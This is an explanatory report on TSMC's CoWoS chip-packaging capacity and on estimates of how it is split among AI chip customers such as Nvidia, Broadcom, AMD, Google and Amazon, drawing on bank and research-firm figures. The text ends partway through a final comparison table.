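# Who gets TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity: estimates of each AI chip customer's share

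## What CoWoS packaging is and how much of it TSMC can do

CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate, is a process for joining an AI chip's processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) to its memory inside one package. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, developed the process and has used it in volume production since 2012. Its early customers were few and specialised. According to TSMC's *CoWoS®*, Xilinx used it for programmable chips in 2012 and Nvidia for a data-centre GPU in 2016. Demand rose sharply after generative AI arrived in late 2022. Most high-end AI accelerators (chips built mainly to train or run AI models) now depend on it, including Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

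TSMC does not publish how much CoWoS each customer buys. Estimates of customers' shares, such as 60% for Nvidia, come from banks, research firms and trade journalists, who often don't distinguish between capacity (what the lines can process), bookings (capacity a customer has reserved for a coming period) and wafers actually processed. A customer's share can differ across these measures. Converting between shares and wafers also requires a figure for total capacity, which TSMC does not publish either.

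### Why an accelerator needs it

An accelerator can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the data. Designers therefore surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that together deliver several terabytes a second. Each stack needs more than a thousand short data lines. Circuit boards and ordinary organic substrates cannot hold wiring that dense, according to SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki*. CoWoS instead connects the processor and memory through an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring beneath them.

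The interposer also lets chipmakers build processors larger than a single die can be. A lithography machine can expose only a little over 800 square millimetres of silicon in one shot, an area the industry calls one reticle. A larger processor has to consist of several dies, which the interposer wires together closely enough for them to work as one.

### One package through the line

TSMC's *HPC Wafer Level System Integration* describes CoWoS as a "chip-last" process, in which the interposer is made first and the expensive chips are attached afterwards. The packaging plant receives finished processor dies from TSMC's own fabs and HBM stacks from memory makers such as SK Hynix and Samsung. For most accelerators new in 2026, the processor dies are made on N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process family.

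WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* describes how TSMC makes the original version of CoWoS, which uses silicon interposers. In the "chip-on-wafer" step, machines place the dies and memory stacks side by side on a wafer of interposers and bond them through tiny solder joints called micro-bumps. TSMC then thins the wafer from the back to expose the vertical copper connections running through the silicon, adds larger solder bumps, and cuts the wafer into separate modules. Each module goes onto a substrate, the small board that connects it to the rest of the computer.

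Capacity figures count interposer wafers, which are separate from the N3 wafers that the processor dies are cut from. The work can also be split, with TSMC doing the chip-on-wafer part and another company attaching the modules to substrates.

### Three variants

The variants differ in what the interposer is made of. In CoWoS-S it is one piece of silicon, which gives the densest wiring over the whole area, but TSMC offers it only up to 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 square millimetres. Large pieces of silicon are expensive and tend to warp.

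CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, whose lines are at least 2 micrometres wide. The layers flex a little, which relieves the strain when the chips and substrate expand at different rates. TSMC has made CoWoS-R in volume since 2023.

CoWoS-L combines an organic layer, which carries power and the less demanding signals, with small embedded silicon bridges that provide dense wiring only where two chips meet. TSMC presented it in its 2022 annual report as a way past the size limit of a silicon interposer. Volume production began in 2024 with interposers of 3.5 reticles, and TSMC expected several products with larger interposers to follow in 2026, according to its 2025 annual report.

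CoWoS-L is now the mainstream choice. In *谁在抢CoWoS？* ("Who is grabbing CoWoS?", July 2026), the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs under CoWoS-L, its Vera processor under CoWoS-R, and its Quantum and Spectrum network switches under CoWoS-S. It also lists the older Hopper GPUs under CoWoS-L, which is doubtful because Nvidia began shipping Hopper in 2022, two years before CoWoS-L reached volume production.

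### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

A CoWoS wafer is 300 mm across, so its area is π × 150², or about 70,700 square millimetres. Interposers keep growing. TSMC (2026) announced in April that it was producing packages of 5.5 reticles and planned one of 14 reticles for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. Taking one reticle as 818 square millimetres, which is what TSMC's figure of 2,700 for 3.3 reticles implies, the sums come out like this:

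| Interposer size | Area (mm²) | Wafer area ÷ interposer area | Whole squares that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,700 | 26 | about 17 |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,500 | 16 | about 10 |
| 14 reticles | 11,500 | 6 | 3 |

The last column is lower because square interposers don't fill a round wafer, and larger squares waste more area at the edge. Real interposers are rarely exactly square, so actual counts vary somewhat. Still, a customer that moves from 3.3 to 5.5 reticles gets around 40% fewer packages from each wafer. If TSMC doubled its wafer output while every customer made that move, it would produce only about a fifth more packages, though each would hold more silicon and memory.

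TSMC's longer-term solution is to replace round wafers with panels. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports that pilot production of this successor to CoWoS, called CoPoS, is due in mid-2027, with full-scale production in 2028 or 2029.

### What a capacity figure counts

Estimates usually give capacity in wafers per month at the end of a year. A figure of 130,000 for the end of 2026 means that the lines can process 130,000 interposer wafers a month by that December, up from a lower rate in January.

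To get from year-end figures to an annual total, the simplest method is to assume that capacity grows in a straight line. Take 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 130,000 at the end of 2026:

annual capacity ≈ 12 × (70,000 + 130,000) ÷ 2 = 1,200,000 wafers

Multiplying the December figure by twelve would give 1,560,000, which is 30% more than the 1.2 million estimated by assuming straight-line growth. That assumption is a guess, because capacity rises in steps as new plants open. If most of the new tools started up in the autumn, the true total would be lower than 1.2 million.

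Capacity figures are also easy to misread because some cover only TSMC's lines and others include other companies' lines. In June 2025 the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC's monthly capacity would reach 88,000 wafers by the end of 2026, up 26% on the year, and that worldwide annual capacity for CoWoS and similar processes would be 1.313 million wafers in 2026. The 26% growth implies that TSMC would start the year at about 70,000 wafers a month. If its capacity then rose in a straight line, TSMC could process about 950,000 wafers in 2026, which would leave some 365,000, over a quarter of the worldwide total, to other companies.

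Those companies are mainly outside packagers such as ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor. The July 2026 figures from 华尔街见闻 put ASE and SPIL at 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 50,000 a year later, and Amkor at 20,000 and then 30,000. In June TrendForce, relaying Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, gave a similar figure for outside packagers in 2026, 50,000 to 60,000, in addition to 120,000 to 140,000 at TSMC. UBS estimates a lower industry total of 160,000 at the end of 2026, rising to 250,000 a year later.

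Adding the outside capacity to TSMC's can count the same wafer twice, because ASE may finish a wafer that TSMC started. In *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (March 2026), Galen Zeng of the research firm IDC attributed ASE's growth in this business mainly to attaching modules to substrates and to probing chips, with full-process packaging still to come.

### The record since 2022

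TSMC has no published year-by-year series, so the figures here come from several sources. The starting point of about 10,000 wafers a month comes from the Wallstreetcn article. For 2023 to 2025, Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* passed on estimates by the newsletter SemiVision around the end of 2024. The 2025 figure was then a forecast, and it held up. Equipment makers later put 2025 at 70,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), a Chinese relay of a DIGITIMES report. The 2028 figure comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which took it from the Taiwanese site TechNews.

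| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) | Source and its date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | 华尔街见闻, July 2026 |
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Nenni, about December 2024 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Nenni, about December 2024 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Nenni, about December 2024 (forecast) |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce, June 2026 (forecast) |
| 2027 | 170,000–200,000 | 华尔街见闻, July 2026 (forecast) |
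| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 (forecast) |

The sources do not always specify the month, so "end of" is partly an interpretation for the earlier rows. Estimates for 2027 also vary more widely than the range given. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, DIGITIMES, 2026) treated 200,000 as the minimum and said optimists in the market expected 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year, as much as TechNews reported for 2028.

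TSMC itself talks in growth rates. At its Taiwan symposium in May 2026 the company forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow at a compound rate of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, as the Reuters reporter Lee (2026), in *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030*, recorded. This allows a rough check on the table:

10,000 × 1.8⁵ ≈ 189,000 wafers a month in 2027

The result falls inside the reported range. TSMC said "more than" 80%, which favours the upper half of that range, because growing from 10,000 to 170,000 would take only 76% a year, while reaching 200,000 would take 82%. But the check depends heavily on the starting figure, which is the vaguest in the table. At 80% a year, a 2022 capacity of 9,000 wafers a month would grow to 170,000, and a capacity of 12,000 would grow to 227,000.

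Press accounts of the symposium also differ on what TSMC was measuring. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) applies the rate to CoWoS and SoIC combined. SoIC is TSMC's process for stacking dies vertically. *TSMC Symposium* (Brown, 2026) describes the rate as growth "over the next several years". Reuters gives definite start and end years, and most of that period has already passed. Applying 80% to 130,000 wafers at the end of 2026 would give 234,000 for 2027, well above what the company's forecast supports.

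In August 2026 Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said the company had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Doubling the end-2023 figure three times gives 104,000 to 128,000, close to the estimates for the end of 2026.

### How the forecast for 2026 moved

In May 2024, TSMC announced plans to grow CoWoS capacity by over 60% a year until at least 2026, which AnandTech said would bring it to more than four times the 2023 level. Based on the table's 2023 figures, that would be roughly 53,000 to 66,000 wafers a month, about half of what analysts now expect. By October 2024, TSMC was talking about doubling capacity in both 2024 and 2025, according to TechPowerUp.

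Outside forecasts then rose, fell and rose again. In December 2024, TrendForce (2024) relayed a figure of 90,000 for the end of 2026, and SemiVision gave a range of 90,000 to 110,000. Wccftech, a less reliable outlet, gave 130,000 at around the same time, which now looks like the most accurate of these forecasts. The DIGITIMES forecast of June 2025 was lower, at 88,000, because its analysts expected shipments of Nvidia's high-end GPUs to slow.

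The large revision came in November 2025, when Morgan Stanley raised its estimate from 100,000 to between 120,000 and 130,000, according to iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast*. The bank reasoned that TSMC would have more dies to package because it had decided to add 20,000 wafers a month of N3 capacity after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Taiwan to secure supply for Rubin. In March 2026, IDC's estimate was 125,000. By July, equipment makers said that TSMC had first planned 110,000 but would end the year above 130,000.

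Both the cut and the increase came from changed views of demand. Analysts base their forecasts of TSMC's capacity partly on how many chips they expect its customers to order, so these forecasts are not fully independent evidence about those customers.

### What slows expansion

Packaging plants take less time to build than leading-edge fabs, but they still take many months. TSMC began work on its Chiayi site in May 2024 and had steel frames up by the end of that year. To save time in Tainan, it bought an existing factory from the display maker Innolux, with small-scale production planned for late 2025. SemiVision estimated that the Tainan building had floor space for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. That is an upper limit on its CoWoS capacity, and SemiVision doubted that TSMC would use all the space for CoWoS, since SoIC and other processes need room too. In May 2026 TSMC had five other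 advanced packaging plants under construction, and by July crews at nearly all its new sites were working around the clock.

When a module fails after bonding, its HBM and processor dies are lost too, so yield matters more than the price of an interposer would suggest. TSMC seems to have yield under control on its current largest size. Jun He put yields on 5.5-reticle packages above 98%, and at 99% for some products. But each larger size brings new warping and alignment problems, and TSMC's engineers have less time to solve them because the company has shortened the gap between CoWoS generations from about two years to one.

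TSMC's expansion also depends on how soon it can get the tools. On an earnings call in early 2026, its management said it did "not foresee any bottlenecks" because it books with toolmakers well in advance, according to the transcript on AllMind AI. But in July toolmakers told DIGITIMES that TSMC had still not divided its orders among them, and that they needed at least seven to nine months from order to shipment. Wallstreetcn reports lead times of more than a year for bonding and inspection machines. In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* still put lead times at eight months. With an eight-month lead time, a machine ordered in December 2026 would arrive in August 2027, leaving TSMC four months to install and qualify it in time to count towards the year-end figure.

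## Who has booked the capacity, according to banks and trade reports

Most published figures for customers' shares of CoWoS originate with Morgan Stanley's chip analysts in Taipei and Hong Kong or the trade paper DIGITIMES. Both estimate how many wafers each company has booked, and both give Nvidia more than half for 2026. Morgan Stanley's successive forecasts for 2026 put Nvidia's share between 56% and 60%, Broadcom's at about a fifth and AMD's at 9%. For 2027, the bank expects Nvidia to fall below half because AMD and MediaTek are growing faster. These shares are of all CoWoS-type wafers, including those that ASE, SPIL and Amkor process, although news reports often present them as shares of TSMC's capacity.

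### How analysts arrive at a figure

Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Supply Chain*, a Morgan Stanley report from May, that their estimates come from "Asian supply chain checks" and not from the bank's US analysts, who cover Nvidia and AMD. Supply chain checks are conversations with companies that deal with TSMC or its customers, such as toolmakers, packagers and chip designers. Each company has only some of the information, so the analysts have to combine their accounts. A toolmaker knows how many machines TSMC has ordered but not whose chips will go through them, while a design firm knows its own booking and little about anyone else's.

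One way to test a wafer estimate is to convert the wafers into chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's B300 GPU will use 390,000 wafers in 2026. At 14 packages per wafer, that makes 5.46 million GPUs. Each has eight stacks of HBM, so together they would need about 43.7 million stacks. If memory makers expected to sell far fewer, the wafer estimate would probably be too high.

DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* also relies on the supply chain, attributing its estimate for 2026 to equipment suppliers.

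TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Capacity Will Continuously Adjust to Meet Actual Demand* (2025) put Nvidia at over 60% of demand in 2025. Morgan Stanley's figure for the same year is 62%, or 425,000 of 690,000 wafers. The TrendForce figure comes from its own research, but many of its news items relay Taiwanese newspaper reports and add no new evidence.

Other news sites repeat the bank's numbers, sometimes incorrectly. 快科技's *台积电订单排名出炉* (2026) reported 910,000 Nvidia wafers as 910,000 chips. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* gives Nvidia 53.4% for 2026, but Nvidia's share was 56% in Morgan Stanley's figures at the time (780,000 wafers out of about 1.39 million). The 53.4% may come from dividing the new 780,000 figure by an old total, 1.461 million, which the bank had already replaced in May.

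### What a booking commits a customer to

Booking contracts are not public, but customers have been able to give back reserved capacity. According to Morgan Stanley, as relayed by Saleem in the Wccftech article *Morgan Stanley*, AMD and Broadcom gave up CoWoS-S capacity as their demand weakened, which let Nvidia convert it to CoWoS-L for its own GPUs. In March 2025 TrendForce attributed a change in TSMC's capacity plans to earlier overbooking by customers. Buyers have a reason to request more of a scarce service than they need, so adding up their requests can overstate what they will use.

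Morgan Stanley mixes these meanings. Chan and colleagues label their customer figures "allocation", "capacity demand" and "consumption" in different headings, and write of "bookings" in the text. The figures look more like an allocation than a list of requests. About 1.2 million of the 1.479 million wafers in their 2026 table are at TSMC, which is about the same as the straight-line estimate of what its lines could process that year. If customers asked for much more than they could get, most of the excess is not in the table.

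### How the forecast for 2026 moved

In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected customers to need about 1 million wafers in 2026, with 595,000 for Nvidia, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). TSMC would process about 510,000 of Nvidia's wafers. Amkor and ASE would take about 80,000, for products such as the Vera server processor and automotive chips. Later estimates were much higher:

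| Estimate | Total for 2026 (wafers) | Nvidia (wafers) | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, July 2025 | about 1,000,000 | 595,000 | 60% |
| DIGITIMES, December 2025 | not given | 800,000–850,000 | "over half" |
| Morgan Stanley, May 2026 | 1,479,000 | 875,000 | 59% |
| Morgan Stanley, mid-2026 | 1,384,000 | 780,000 | 56% |
| UBS, July 2026 | 1,307,000 | not given | not given |

Between July 2025 and May 2026, the bank raised its estimate of total wafers by 48% and its estimate for Nvidia by 47%, so Nvidia's share hardly changed. Multiplying the 60% share by the July 2025 total gives 280,000 fewer wafers than the bank's May 2026 estimate for Nvidia.

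The extra wafers were for Nvidia's older chips rather than Rubin, its newest. The July 2025 forecast was for 2.4 million Rubin GPUs in 2026, while the May 2026 forecast was for 2.08 million. The older B300 took more wafers than Rubin, and another 75,000 went to the even older H200.

By late June the bank had cut its 2026 figure for Nvidia by 95,000 wafers. 快科技 reported that Nvidia's CoWoS-L wafers, used for its main GPUs, would grow 40% to 910,000 in 2027. That implies 650,000 in 2026, unchanged from May, so the cut must have fallen on H200s, Vera processors or network chips.

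DIGITIMES's estimate that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers is harder to turn into a percentage. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* presented the booking as more than half of TSMC's capacity, but the DIGITIMES article also covered expansion at ASE, Amkor and UMC, so the estimate may include wafers processed there. The booking is 54% to 57% of Morgan Stanley's May total for the whole industry. If all of it were at TSMC, it would be 67% to 71% of the 1.2 million wafers TSMC might process.

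Two estimates are lower, perhaps mainly because they count fewer of Nvidia's products. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* gave Nvidia about 650,000 wafers, roughly half of 2026 output. The investment bank KeyBanc also estimated 650,000, rising to 840,000 in 2027, according to Rallies' *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units*. KeyBanc's figure refers to GPU production, and Morgan Stanley has the same 650,000 for Nvidia's CoWoS-L wafers alone. KeyBanc's 2027 forecast is 31% below Morgan Stanley's total for Nvidia, but if KeyBanc left out processors and switches, it is only 8% below Morgan Stanley's comparable figure of 910,000.

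### The customer tables for 2026 and 2027

Wallstreetcn published Morgan Stanley's mid-2026 forecasts for both years. 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026) reported the bank's September update, with figures for five customers. The figures below are in thousands of wafers, and the shares are calculated from them.

| Customer | 2026, as of May | 2026, as of mid-2026 | 2027, as of mid-2026 | 2027, as of September |
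|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 875 (59%) | 780 (56%) | 1,222 (46%) | 1,222 (49%) |
| Broadcom | 290 (20%) | 300 (22%) | 484 (18%) | 484 (19%) |
| AMD | 130 (9%) | 130 (9%) | 530 (20%) | 345 (14%) |
| MediaTek | 40 (3%) | 40 (3%) | 180 (7%) | 180 (7%) |
| Amazon (Annapurna and Alchip) | 88 (6%) | 88 (6%) | 126 (5%) | not given |
| Marvell | 17 (1%) | 17 (1%) | 64 (2%) | 90 (4%) |
| GUC | 14 (1%) | 14 (1%) | 60 (2%) | not given |
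| Others | 25 (2%) | 15 (1%) | 16 (1%) | not given |
| Total | 1,479 | 1,384 | 2,682 | 2,509 |

Wallstreetcn rounds Nvidia's 2027 figure to 1.2 million wafers, but it also reports an increase of 442,000 from 780,000, which gives 1.222 million. With that figure, the column's entries add up to its total. 快科技 has slightly higher totals, 1.394 million and 2.694 million, probably because they include a few small customers.

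In late August, DIGITIMES still reported the bank's view that AMD would gain share at Nvidia's expense (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*). By 11 September, the bank had cut its forecast of AMD's 2027 wafers by 185,000 from the mid-2026 figure, which equals the whole fall in the industry total from 2.694 million to 2.509 million. The bank still expects AMD's share to rise from 9%, but to 14% instead of 20%. Nvidia's wafer forecast for 2027 did not change, but its share rose by three points because the industry total fell.

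The bank made the cut because outside packagers were starting up on Venice, AMD's next server processor, more slowly than it had expected, according to 金融界. It lowered its Venice forecast to 210,000 wafers and 4.4 million processors. In June it had expected 6.75 million processors, according to TechNews' *大摩預估 AMD Venice 出貨量將超車輝達 Vera，台積電成最大贏家* (2026). TSMC would have to take on about 80,000 of the Venice wafers, using capacity that AMD wanted for GPUs. Subtracting Venice from AMD's total leaves about 135,000 wafers for everything else, down from 260,000 in the mid-2026 table, so AMD's GPUs lost more wafers than Venice did.

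After this cut, Morgan Stanley's total for 2027 is within 2% of UBS's 2.475 million. The two banks may well be talking to the same suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Morgan Stanley has since also lowered its 2027 forecast for Amazon's Trainium3 from 2.38 million chips to 2 million, according to Faisal (2026) in *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips*, published on 3 December. At the 17 packages per wafer that Chan and colleagues assume, the forecast falls from 140,000 wafers to about 118,000. The article comes from a small news site, but its 2026 figure of 1.7 million chips matches the one in the bank's May report.

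### Counting only TSMC's wafers

Whether Nvidia has more or less than half in 2027 depends on what one counts. In the mid-2026 table, about 270,000 of AMD's 530,000 wafers are for Venice, which AMD planned to have packaged mainly by ASE, SPIL and Amkor. Removing those wafers changes Nvidia's share like this:

with Venice: 1,222 ÷ 2,682 = 45.6%

without Venice: 1,222 ÷ (2,682 − 270) = 50.7%

A reader interested in TSMC's own lines, or in AI accelerators, has good reason to leave Venice out. But Nvidia sells a server processor too. The May report implies that Amkor and ASE package all of Nvidia's Vera processors in 2026, because its 90,000 Vera wafers match the 60,000 CoWoS-R wafers at Amkor and 30,000 at ASE. For 2027 the bank forecast 5.75 million Vera processors. At 23 per wafer, those need 250,000 wafers, and removing them as well gives:

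without Venice or Vera: (1,222 − 250) ÷ (2,682 − 270 − 250) = 45.0%

Nvidia's share then returns to its original level. The figure of 250,000 wafers for Vera is uncertain, since Wallstreetcn says only that Vera needs more than 100,000. With 100,000, Nvidia's share would be 48.5%. Either way, excluding AMD's processors but not Nvidia's gives Nvidia a larger share than a consistent count would.

For 2026, Chan and colleagues split the larger customers' wafers between TSMC and outside packagers, so TSMC's wafers can be counted separately. Nvidia's split adds up to 30,000 wafers fewer than its total. The table below is based on the assumptions that TSMC packages the missing wafers and that customers without a published split use only TSMC.

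| Customer, 2026 as of May | Outside TSMC (thousand wafers) | At TSMC (thousand wafers) | Share of all wafers | Share of TSMC's wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 165 | 710 | 59% | 59% |
| Broadcom | 30 | 260 | 20% | 22% |
| AMD | 50 | 80 | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon (Annapurna and Alchip) | 30 | 58 | 6% | 5% |
| All others | 0 | 96 | 6% | 8% |
| Total | 275 | 1,204 | 100% | 100% |

Nvidia's share is the same on both counts because it outsources about the same fraction of its packaging as its rivals do combined, while AMD's share falls by a quarter.

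Server processor packaging is likely to keep moving from TSMC to other companies. In November DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported that TSMC was giving priority to AI accelerators, so processor orders were going to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that TSMC will still package 85.8% of the 26 million high-end cloud accelerators shipped in 2027.

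Analysts disagree about whether TSMC will package all of Google's TPUs. JPMorgan expected ASE to win part of the work on the TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3, as well as Venice and Vera, according to iTiger. Chan and colleagues had also expected outside packagers to take some TPUs, but by May they thought TSMC would package them all.

### Whose name is on the order

Google is one of the largest users of CoWoS, but it isn't on Morgan Stanley's list of customers because its chip partners place the orders. The May report's breakdown by chip gives Broadcom 145,000 wafers for Google's Ironwood TPU and 80,000 for a later generation, Sunfish. That leaves 65,000 of Broadcom's 290,000 for network switches and other customers' chips. MediaTek's 40,000 are all for a third TPU, Zebrafish. Together, Google's chips take 265,000 wafers, or 18% of the 2026 total, which puts Google second to Nvidia.

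TPUs account for 78% of Broadcom's wafers in the bank's breakdown, although Wallstreetcn describes Broadcom's main CoWoS product as network switch chips. MediaTek's 2027 booking also appears to be entirely for Google, because 180,000 wafers at 20 packages each make 3.6 million chips, the same number of Zebrafish TPUs that Wallstreetcn reports. If TPUs kept their 78% share of Broadcom's wafers in 2027, Google would need about 555,000 wafers, more than AMD in either forecast. That is a rough guess, because Broadcom is adding customers. According to the September update, AI labs have booked 15,000 to 30,000 of Broadcom's wafers for 2027.

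Some of Google's chips will not appear in a CoWoS table under any company's name. Morgan Stanley expects Intel to make nearly 3 million packages for another MediaTek-designed TPU, Humufish, by the end of 2028, using Intel's competing EMIB-T process. Google's share of CoWoS could therefore fall without Google making fewer chips.

Amazon's orders also go through several companies. Chan and colleagues put Trainium at 100,000 wafers in 2026, but their lines for Annapurna, Amazon's own chip unit, and Alchip, a design firm, add up to 88,000. The other 12,000 are probably in Marvell's line, which includes exactly that many wafers of CoWoS-R, the variant Annapurna also uses. Work can move between these companies. An earlier Morgan Stanley forecast had Alchip at 50,000 wafers for Trainium3, according to GMT8 Press; by May the bank had cut its forecast for Alchip to 26,000 and put Annapurna at 62,000.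 That change matters to Alchip's investors but is little help in estimating how many chips Amazon will get.

It is unclear who the final customer is for the capacity booked by GUC, another design firm. TechNews' *向台積電下訂產能、CPO 技術有望深化，外資改點讚創意* (2026) cited an estimate that GUC had booked about 60,000 wafers for 2027, possibly for a cloud company's new chip. It named Google, Tesla and Meta among GUC's potential large customers but did not link the booking to any of them.

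Nvidia places its own orders, but they are not all for GPUs. Its 875,000 wafers in the May forecast include 90,000 for Vera and 60,000 for a line that combines Spectrum network switches with CPX, an inference processor. Leaving out both lines and assigning each accelerator to the company that designed it gives a different ranking for 2026:

| Company | Wafers for accelerators (thousands) | Share |
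|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 725 | 62% |
| Google | 265 | 23% |
| Amazon | 100 | 9% |
| AMD | 75 | 6% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 1% |

The shares are calculated from the 1.174 million wafers that the bank assigns to named accelerators. They leave out CPX and any accelerators that Broadcom makes for companies other than Google, so the true figures for Nvidia and Google could differ slightly. The research group Epoch AI also assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium to Amazon, so its shares are closer to these than to those in the bank's customer table.

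## Shares worked out from chip sales

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates CoWoS shares from chip sales instead of bookings, covering Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. It works out how many chips each designer sold, converts that number into wafers, and divides by an estimate of TSMC's capacity. It puts Nvidia's share at 53.4% for 2024 and 58.5% for 2025. These are shares of wafers used, and the series ends before the years that the banks' booking tables cover.

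### Counting the chips

Nvidia reported $111.0 billion in revenue from AI computing products from February to October 2025, but it doesn't publish sales of each GPU model. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among the models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives said on earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price, which is $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200. Estimating AMD's sales takes an extra step because AMD reports GPU and server processor revenue together.

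Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so the estimate starts from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. About $13 billion of that came from custom accelerators, including perhaps $12 billion from Google. To get a price per chip, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's estimated profit margin of around 60%. The newest TPU in the data, v7, costs roughly $5,000 to make and sells to Google for about $12,000.

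Amazon's count is the most reliable, because the company said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. A month earlier, Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million from satellite data and statements about Amazon's data centres. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia was closer to the company's own figure. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, not counting China, and Epoch AI's model estimated 2.54 million.

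### From the sale back to the packaging line

A chip goes through packaging about eight weeks before its sale. Epoch AI therefore assigns two-thirds of each quarter's chips to the quarter before and leaves one-third where it is. Its Trainium2 figures show the effect:

| Quarter of 2025 | Chips sold (thousands) | Chips packaged (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 210 | 237 |
| Second | 250 | 277 |
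| Third | 290 | 320 |
| Fourth | 335 | 372 |
| Year | 1,085 | 1,205 |

The figure for the last quarter, for example, is ⅔ × 390,000 + ⅓ × 335,000 ≈ 372,000. Because Trainium2 sales were growing, Amazon used 11% more packages in 2025 than its sales that year would suggest.

The 390,000 figure is a projection for early 2026, plus or minus 30%. The projection for Google is less certain. It is 441,000 TPUs, based on Broadcom's revenue forecast, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000.

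Sales figures also leave out chips that a company has made but not sold. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of half-finished products. Epoch AI assumes that 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory is GPUs and that about 70% of the half-finished GPUs had already entered packaging, so roughly $4.6 billion of the half-finished products would be GPUs that had entered packaging. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to make, which would put the total at 720,000 GPUs. Its model gives a lower count because Epoch AI assumes that most were B300s, which cost more.

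Export controls left other chips unsold. In April 2025, the US restricted sales of the H20, a GPU that Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia wrote off stock that Epoch AI estimates at 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Reuters reported another 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of the year, probably also meant for China. All of these chips had used CoWoS capacity, so the model adds them back in the months when Nvidia probably made them. It does the same for AMD's MI308X.

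### From packages to wafers

The conversion is one line:

wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer by laying out each chip's dies and memory stacks, working out how large an interposer they need, and counting how many fit on a 300 mm wafer. Yield is the fraction of packages that work. As an illustration, take a million chips at 95% yield:

at 16 packages per wafer: 1,000,000 ÷ (16 × 0.95) ≈ 65,800 wafers

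at 29 packages per wafer: 1,000,000 ÷ (29 × 0.95) ≈ 36,300 wafers

A GPU with two large processor dies, like the B200, will be nearer the first figure, and one with a single die, like the H100 or H200, will be nearer the second. On those assumptions, Nvidia's half-finished GPUs would account for about 47,000 wafers and its stranded chips for about 49,000. Together they make up about a quarter of the model's estimate of 377,000 wafers for Nvidia in 2025, so that estimate depends heavily on how Epoch AI interprets the company's inventory.

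Yield matters less now than it did. The model assumes yields of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat less for the newer CoWoS-L. In a separate estimate of the B200's cost, Epoch AI used a range of 65% to 95% for CoWoS-L. At 65%, the same chips would need 46% more wafers than at 95%. In May 2026, CoWoS yields were reported to be above 98% (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*). If TSMC was already close to that in 2025, the model slightly overstates how many wafers Nvidia needed.

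### The results beside other estimates

The table shows Epoch AI's results alongside JPMorgan's wafer estimates, which Epoch AI cites as a check, and SemiVision's forecast of 2025 shares, which Nenni reposted on SemiWiki.

| Customer | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 | JPMorgan, 2024 | JPMorgan, 2025 | SemiVision, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 187,000 (53.4%) | 377,000 (58.5%) | 192,000 | – | 63% |
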